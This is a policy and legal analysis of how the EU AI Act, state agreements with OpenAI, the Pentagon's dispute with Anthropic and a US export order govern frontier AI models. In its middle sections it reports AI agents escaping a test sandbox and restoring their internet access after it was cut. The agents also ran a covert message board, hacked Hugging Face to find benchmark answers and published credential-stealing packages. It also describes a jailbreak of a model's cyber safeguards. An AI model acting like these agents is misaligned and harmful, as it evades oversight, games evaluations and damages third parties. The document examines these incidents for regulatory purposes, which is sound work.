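Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, to make a developer withdraw a frontier model from the European market. The American laws do not include this power. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model or require safeguards. The Act describes the danger in general terms and sets separate conditions for each power. Its rules on accident reports, however, rely on a list of harms, which may not cover the way OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026.

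### A general definition of danger

The Act's closest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must come specifically from "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

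This definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or list behaviours. The American definition of catastrophic risk excluded a supervised model whose bad advice causes an explosion at a chemical plant. The EU definition could include that danger if many plants relied on the same model, because the harm could then spread. Because the definition includes the word "actual", a harm that nobody could have foreseen counts once it has happened. The definition also stays current without amendment because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. However, a model that can help someone build a weapon stops having high-impact capabilities once better models overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

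Because comparing abilities is difficult, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but must prove it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in an annex to the Act. A developer that disagrees with such a designation can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

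The Commission can change much of this without a new law. The Act requires it to amend the computation threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary, and allows it to update the criteria in the annex. The Commission is already reviewing the threshold, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. But its power to amend, like California's yearly review, covers which models the rules apply to and not the definition of a serious incident.

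### From an alert to a recall

The Act sets out a series of powers, each with its own condition.

| Power | What it allows | What the Act requires first |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alert (Article 90) | A scientific panel warns the Commission | Reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| Document request (Article 91) | The Commission obtains documents and information | Nothing for documents the Act already requires; other information must be necessary to assess compliance |
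| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission or its experts test the model | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | The Commission requires safeguards | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission limits or ends supply of the model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |

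Under Article 90, the panel sends its alerts to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the voting rule as a simple majority of the panel's members. Suspicion is a low standard, which suits an alert because an alert only lets the Commission look further. The words "concrete identifiable" are less suited to unknown dangers, because experts who see a model behaving strangely but cannot name what might go wrong may not have enough for an alert on that ground. However, the Commission does not need an alert to act, and it can routinely ask for documents under Article 91.

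Evaluations under Article 92 go further, because the Commission can demand access to the model itself, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out what this may involve. The Commission can demand a model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers try. These rules could give the Commission the knowledge it needs to use its formal authority. Until August 2026, it could only request access. When Anthropic had not given EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model, a Commission spokesperson promised to obtain it "if needed" once the powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

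Article 93 contains all the powers that change what a developer does, but it sets looser conditions for withdrawing a model than for requiring safeguards. The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern based on evidence to require safeguards, while it needs only to show that a withdrawal is necessary and appropriate. In practice the courts would expect more justification for a withdrawal, because EU law requires official action to be proportionate. Still, if a danger appeared so suddenly that nobody had evaluated it, the Commission could use the open wording to try to act without waiting for tests.

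The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and take no further action. The developer, which knows the most about the model, then proposes the remedy and the Commission approves it, much as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts. But the developer cannot rewrite a binding commitment on its own, whereas in California it can rewrite its safety framework. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks a commitment or if the risk changes significantly.

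Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission may also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. A serious danger will often suggest a breach, because developers have a broad duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The regulation sets no maximum length for such an order and does not provide for a hearing beforehand. A developer could challenge the order's legal basis, because the Commission made the regulation under two articles that let it set the details of evaluations and fines, and neither mentions emergency orders.

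Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the supply of a model to others. If a developer uses a dangerous model only internally, it has nothing to withdraw. A requirement to add safeguards might reach internal use, but only if the Act applies to the model.

### Fines and review

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, and Article 101 backs those requests with fines. A developer that intentionally or negligently refuses a measure, withholds documents or access, or otherwise breaks the rules can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, but the American states' maximum fines do not depend on the company's size.

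Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul the Commission's other binding decisions, but these normally stay in force while the judges consider them, so the developer usually has to comply with a mistaken order until it is annulled.

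In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls informal technical discussions with developers its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not sufficient.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

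The trouble had begun during training in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents, which were copies of a model working on separate tasks, started using a shared internal service as a message board, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed part of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity brought the service down, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had restored both the message board and their internet access.

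The agents were looking for answers to the exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and over several days from 10 July they broke into its systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, though others declined to join. OpenAI found that none of this improved the scores.

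Hugging Face detected the break-in by itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. In an update to that statement, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as a research prototype it had never intended to release. The prototype drove most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released on 9 July, repeated one part of it and copied private test data into a public dataset.

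OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the prototype and delayed some of its training. Officials could not have ordered a stop in time because none of them knew that anything was wrong. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. It later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

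### Whether it was a "serious incident"

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of four results.

The first result is death or serious harm to someone's health, and nobody has reported any. The next is a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Hugging Face does not currently count as critical infrastructure under EU law. Even if it did, the disruption was not irreversible, because the company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

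An incident also counts if it infringes duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights. This could matter if the agents had taken personal data, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. The institute found nothing on the public record pointing to a serious enough infringement.

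The last possibility is serious harm to property or the environment. The institute argues that "property" in this definition appears to mean physical objects, and that the agents damaged none. A break-in that forces a company to rebuild its systems would then not count as harm to property, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reached a similar view of the American state laws.

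The mismatch comes from the order in which the Act was drafted. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model set up for some use. Its drafters first wrote rules for systems with a particular purpose, such as a program that screens job applicants. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but kept the definition of serious incidents they had written for systems.

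The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as examples. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. A sceptic could object that a breach "related to the model" means an attack on the model, whereas here the models were the attackers. The institute replies that a model which copies out its own weights is also an attacker, so the Commission must have had such cases in mind.

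That is a sensible reading, but neither document binds the courts. The EU's judges consider a law's purpose as well as its words, and the purpose of these reports is to tell the Commission about risks that only developers can see. But they might hesitate to uphold a fine that depended on stretching a definition that the legislature could have amended.

Developers have so far reported incidents inconsistently. Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* confirmed that OpenAI had told them about its part in the Hugging Face attack before announcing it publicly. But OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute suspects that legal uncertainty was partly to blame, which is plausible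 but unproven. OpenAI later filed a report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the Code allows five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for other serious harm, but sets no obvious deadline when a model misbehaves and nobody can show any harm.

The institute has proposed a different kind of trigger for California, under which developers would report certain events whether or not anyone is harmed. These include a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, and unauthorized access to unreleased weights. Officials could add categories by regulation. Such a list would have covered the July attack, and developers would not have to judge how serious an event was before reporting it. For the EU, the institute asks the Commission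 to clarify its guidelines and suggests rewarding developers that report, or even protecting them from sanctions, as aviation regulators do.

### The research exemption

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so better wording will not help where this exemption applies. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for such research. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules.

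The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test environment. The Act's definition of real-world testing favours the developer, because it covers temporary tests of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI had planned a test inside a laboratory, and the escape was an accident. However, laboratory research is presumably exempt because its effects stay in the laboratory, and the effects of OpenAI's test did not.

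GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement may offer a way around the problem. The Act covers incidents to which a model contributed only indirectly, and OpenAI had released Sol before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's part in the attack could trigger the duty to report, and that the report would then have to describe the prototype too. The argument is reasonable but depends on chance, since it would fail if the prototype had acted alone or if OpenAI had released Sol a month later.

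The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can also place a model on the market by building it into its own system. Models used for purely internal processes can be exempt from this rule, but not if they pose systemic risk, so the rule seems to cover the most capable internal models. However, it applies only when the developer puts the system on the market or into service, and under the Act the developer's own use counts as putting into service only if it happens "in the Union". A prototype that runs on American servers might never meet this condition, even if it attacked a European company.

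On the narrow reading, the Commission has extensive powers over the models a developer sells in Europe but none over a more capable model the developer keeps for itself. Lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to change the Act. The institute suggests extending the reporting duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU, though it is unsure whether the current text allows this.

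### The Commission's enquiries

At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The Commission wrote to both companies in October to ask what had happened and whether the attacks had affected organizations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson for the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

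People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that basis would not depend on the definition of a serious incident, but it would still have to show that the research exemption does not apply. It would be strongest for models that the companies later sold in Europe.

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission may not fine it for anything it did before that date. The Commission might reply that the duties already applied, or focus on how OpenAI has assessed its models since then.

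Officials also have to consider relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. This gives the Commission a reason to hold back that is unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

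## Agreements with a single company

A government can also settle who controls a frontier model by negotiating with its developer, without passing a law on AI. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware reached an agreement with OpenAI that lets a committee of its nonprofit parent stop a release. Four months later the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Both negotiations were about gaps in a contract, and in each case officials could use powers under older laws if the talks failed.

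### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By 2024 it also had a for-profit subsidiary, and it proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so they could have challenged the plan in court. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are everyone. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI instead turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and kept it under the nonprofit's control.

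The most important term in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This is a residual control right, because the committee can act on a danger that nobody listed. OpenAI must also sign an internal contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.

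The committee is only partly independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but only one other director of the nonprofit has to stay off it. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever the board receives, so the committee's knowledge depends largely on the board's. The committee may therefore know too little, because some of OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

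Neither state's terms mention stopping training or internal use. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so it could argue that its approval right covers both. But its explicit power to halt applies to releases, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that drove the attack.

### What OpenAI must tell the states

The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four events:

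- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a change that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially weakens its special shares in some other way;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice does not count as filed until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, though the memorandum does not specify how many days in advance. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. Delaware secured advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

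All these notices concern how OpenAI is organized or where it is based. OpenAI must notify California three weeks before moving its headquarters, but the memorandum does not require it to report that a model has escaped from a test or attacked another company. An official could ask about such an event at the next quarterly meeting, which could be up to three months later.

The attorney general cannot veto any of the four events. An attorney general who objects must persuade OpenAI or go to San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under the memorandum. Three weeks may be long enough to ask a judge for a temporary order, but not for a trial. The memorandum contains no fines, but it preserves the attorney general's existing rights. California's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information. *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* notes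 that both offices reserved the right to go to court. If OpenAI had withheld something important, a judge could in principle intervene, but would find it hard to undo a restructuring that investors had already relied on.

OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent, so it has less freedom than a developer that can rewrite its safety framework at any time. But the memorandum is ambiguous about whether OpenAI may weaken the committee that can halt releases. OpenAI promises that the committee "will continue" to have this power, but the next sentence requires notice of material changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that giving notice is enough, and California could reply that weakening the committee would still break the promise.

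CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics said the deal had many loopholes. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, pointed out that the nonprofit shares its right to dismiss the company's directors. The campaign also thought OpenAI's conduct under the new structure might matter more than the legal terms. This is likely, since most of the terms give power to people inside OpenAI.

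### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The policy governing the Pentagon's use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it.

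In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, noted that labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk treated it as a danger to national security, while compelling it to supply Claude treated it as essential to national security.

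Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and officials then ordered the Pentagon to remove its products within 180 days. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

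### Who decides on a use nobody foresaw

Under the old terms, the Pentagon already had the right to decide on most unforeseen uses, because it could do anything outside the two prohibitions. The difficulty was deciding which uses the prohibitions covered. Suppose analysts wanted Claude to search for spies by combining the location records, purchases and social media posts of millions of Americans, all of which the Pentagon had bought legally. It is unclear whether this counts as "mass surveillance". If the prohibition stays in the contract, Anthropic has a say in whether it applies. If the contract instead permits all lawful uses, the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide whether the search is lawful, and a court might never learn of it if the programme is secret.

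Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. He described this as an approval role in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, having to call a supplier would matter to a commander who needed an exception during an attack.

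The Pentagon's best argument is that a military has to know before an operation that its tools will work, and cannot let a private company decide partway through whether a lawful order goes ahead. Officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to the president, Congress and ultimately voters for such decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Training adds to this uncertainty, because Anthropic decides how each new version of Claude will behave, whatever the contract permits.

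Anthropic's best argument is that a model's developer knows where the model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law gives little protection, because lawmakers have not prohibited the uses they did not foresee. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

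The argument from knowledge is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about Claude's reliability, but how closely a government may watch its citizens is a political question on which a company has no special authority. A seller may still decline to take part in surveillance. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else. It is a weaker reason to stop other companies from buying Claude for their defence work, although the Pentagon replied that an unreliable model is just as dangerous when a subcontractor supplies it.

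### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Section 3252, enacted in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on government purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

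In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. By then the Pentagon had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. Michael had written the risk assessment himself, although the department's rules assign that task to its intelligence chief. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

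The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, and that the company's motives are irrelevant. The Pentagon could not avoid the risk by keeping an old version of Claude indefinitely, and it did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude to find a narrower remedy. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that, on this reading, a software company could count as a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

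Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority accepted Lin's reading of the older statute, but the two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The majority attributed the measures to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and found no link to the company's advocacy. But the Pentagon's lawyers had told Lin that they feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing.

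Court review was slow, and the exclusion was already in force. The Pentagon claimed urgency, gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and sent its supporting materials on 19 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the case, after weighing a private company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during an active conflict. The court's final ruling came almost seven months after the designation.

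The exclusion therefore stands, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government needed to win only once. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has, since 2018, reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

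The two courts decided only whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier that would not give up its role in deciding on unforeseen uses, not who should make those decisions. If the Pentagon can exclude such a supplier, it hardly needs a contractual right to the final decision, because a developer that refuses its demands may lose sales to defence contractors as well as to the Pentagon.

| | OpenAI's safety committee | The Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 |
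|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The committee's own judgment | The department head's finding of a supply chain risk |
| Holder | A committee of the nonprofit's board | The head of the department |
| Permitted action | Safeguards, up to halting a release | Removing a supplier from the department's systems and contracts |
| Review | A state court, if a dispute arises under the memorandum | The D.C. Circuit, which ruled after the exclusion had begun |
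| End | No date; both sides must agree to end the memorandum | No fixed date |

### Bespoke terms or general law

Negotiation was no faster than legislation. Delaware's review took just over a year, about as long as SB 53 took after the veto of SB 1047. The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated from autumn until March without reaching an agreement. By contrast, Hegseth went from an ultimatum to a formal designation in a week. The advantage of an agreement is that the parties can later amend it to close a gap, if both want to, without waiting for a legislature.

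An agreement can also be tailored to one company. The power of OpenAI's safety committee depends on a nonprofit parent, and a law for all developers could not assume that each has one. But the terms reflected the officials' responsibilities too. The attorneys general supervise charities, and they obtained detailed rights over the charity's control of the business. California's memorandum records OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue. A safety agency would probably have asked first for reports of dangerous incidents.

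The public usually sees a negotiated agreement only once it is final, if at all, whereas bills go through public hearings and votes. California's memorandum is public, but it does not require anyone to publish what OpenAI tells the attorney general at their meetings. The emails between Amodei and Michael became public because Anthropic sued. Some secrecy is unavoidable in military contracts, but secrecy keeps other developers from learning what the government will accept and Congress from noticing a gap it might want to fill.

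Terms agreed with one company also do not bind its competitors. The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because a charity controlled it, and they would not have that leverage over a developer that had always been an ordinary company. In the Pentagon's case, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department around the time Anthropic and the department split. If a rival will supply what one developer refuses, that developer loses business and the use goes ahead anyway. Only a general law could apply the same limit to every supplier.

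The greatest weakness of terms negotiated with a single company is that they depend on what each side can do if the talks fail. The attorneys general had the most leverage while OpenAI was waiting for their decision. Once they had agreed, they could only monitor the company and sue. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the measures before the California court could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Most of the pressure therefore came from the government's power over other companies' purchases rather than its own role as a customer. A developer has even less room to refuse the government's terms when it is offering commitments to end a suspension, such as the one in June 2026.

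The presumption that both parties gain from a contract weakens when one can punish the other for not signing. The EU AI Act reduces this problem because it is a general law that sets conditions for a single developer's binding commitments. The American officials instead relied on laws about charities and government purchasing, which do not define when a model is dangerous.

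## The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Most customers could not use Fable again until 1 July. No federal statute specifically empowered officials to stop a frontier model, so the department used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad.

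### From a warning to a shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. They are two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which the public could use, has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for defensive work, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do.

On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned the administration that users could jailbreak Fable, meaning get round its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs the events of the next day, largely from the accounts of anonymous officials. Senior members of the administration held three calls with Dario Amodei and urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei replied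 that this bypass was too specific to pose the risk of a general jailbreak. A White House official said that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had proof.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 that afternoon and took effect at once. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

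Officials have since given more than one account of the danger. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. But the White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Chinese access would be a more natural reason for an export control than a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use too.

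Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

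### How an export rule reached American users

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the department cited. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the department's regulations, covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia.

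Under the same regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign nationals living in America, including those employed by Anthropic, but not lawful permanent residents. American users lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time and each mistake could have been an offence.

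The domestic shutdown was a side effect of the order, because Anthropic did not verify its users' nationality. With such checks, it could have complied and kept serving Americans, any of whom could still have used the jailbreak. Developers now have a reason to collect proof of nationality, and if they do, the next order of this kind will block much less use of their models.

The weakest part of the government's case is the idea that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never the model's weights. The department treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access,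 which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The order's scope is also hard to justify, because the government used a provision about the intelligence services of certain countries to ban users from every country.

The government could reply that access amounts to a transfer, since a rival can train its own model on many of another model's answers. But the regulations exclude a program's machine-readable code from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled. Rozenshtein considered the order's legal basis plausible for this reason. But the argument covers only dangerous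 answers, so it would justify banning all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### What Anthropic agreed to

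Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and let its foreign employees use it, but kept the restrictions on Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos.

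To address Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also made four broader commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
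- to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify officials;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if the situation changes or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). These commitments work much like licence conditions. Yet the provisions Lutnick cited concern foreign access to technology and do not mention computing power for government research or early access for American officials. By offering to lift a costly order, an official can bargain for things the statute does not let them demand.

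The government has not published the NSA's view of Amazon's findings, the level of danger that justified the order, or its reasons for accepting the fix. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the criteria for ending the restriction. In August five senators were still asking which standards applied and how a company could challenge a decision.

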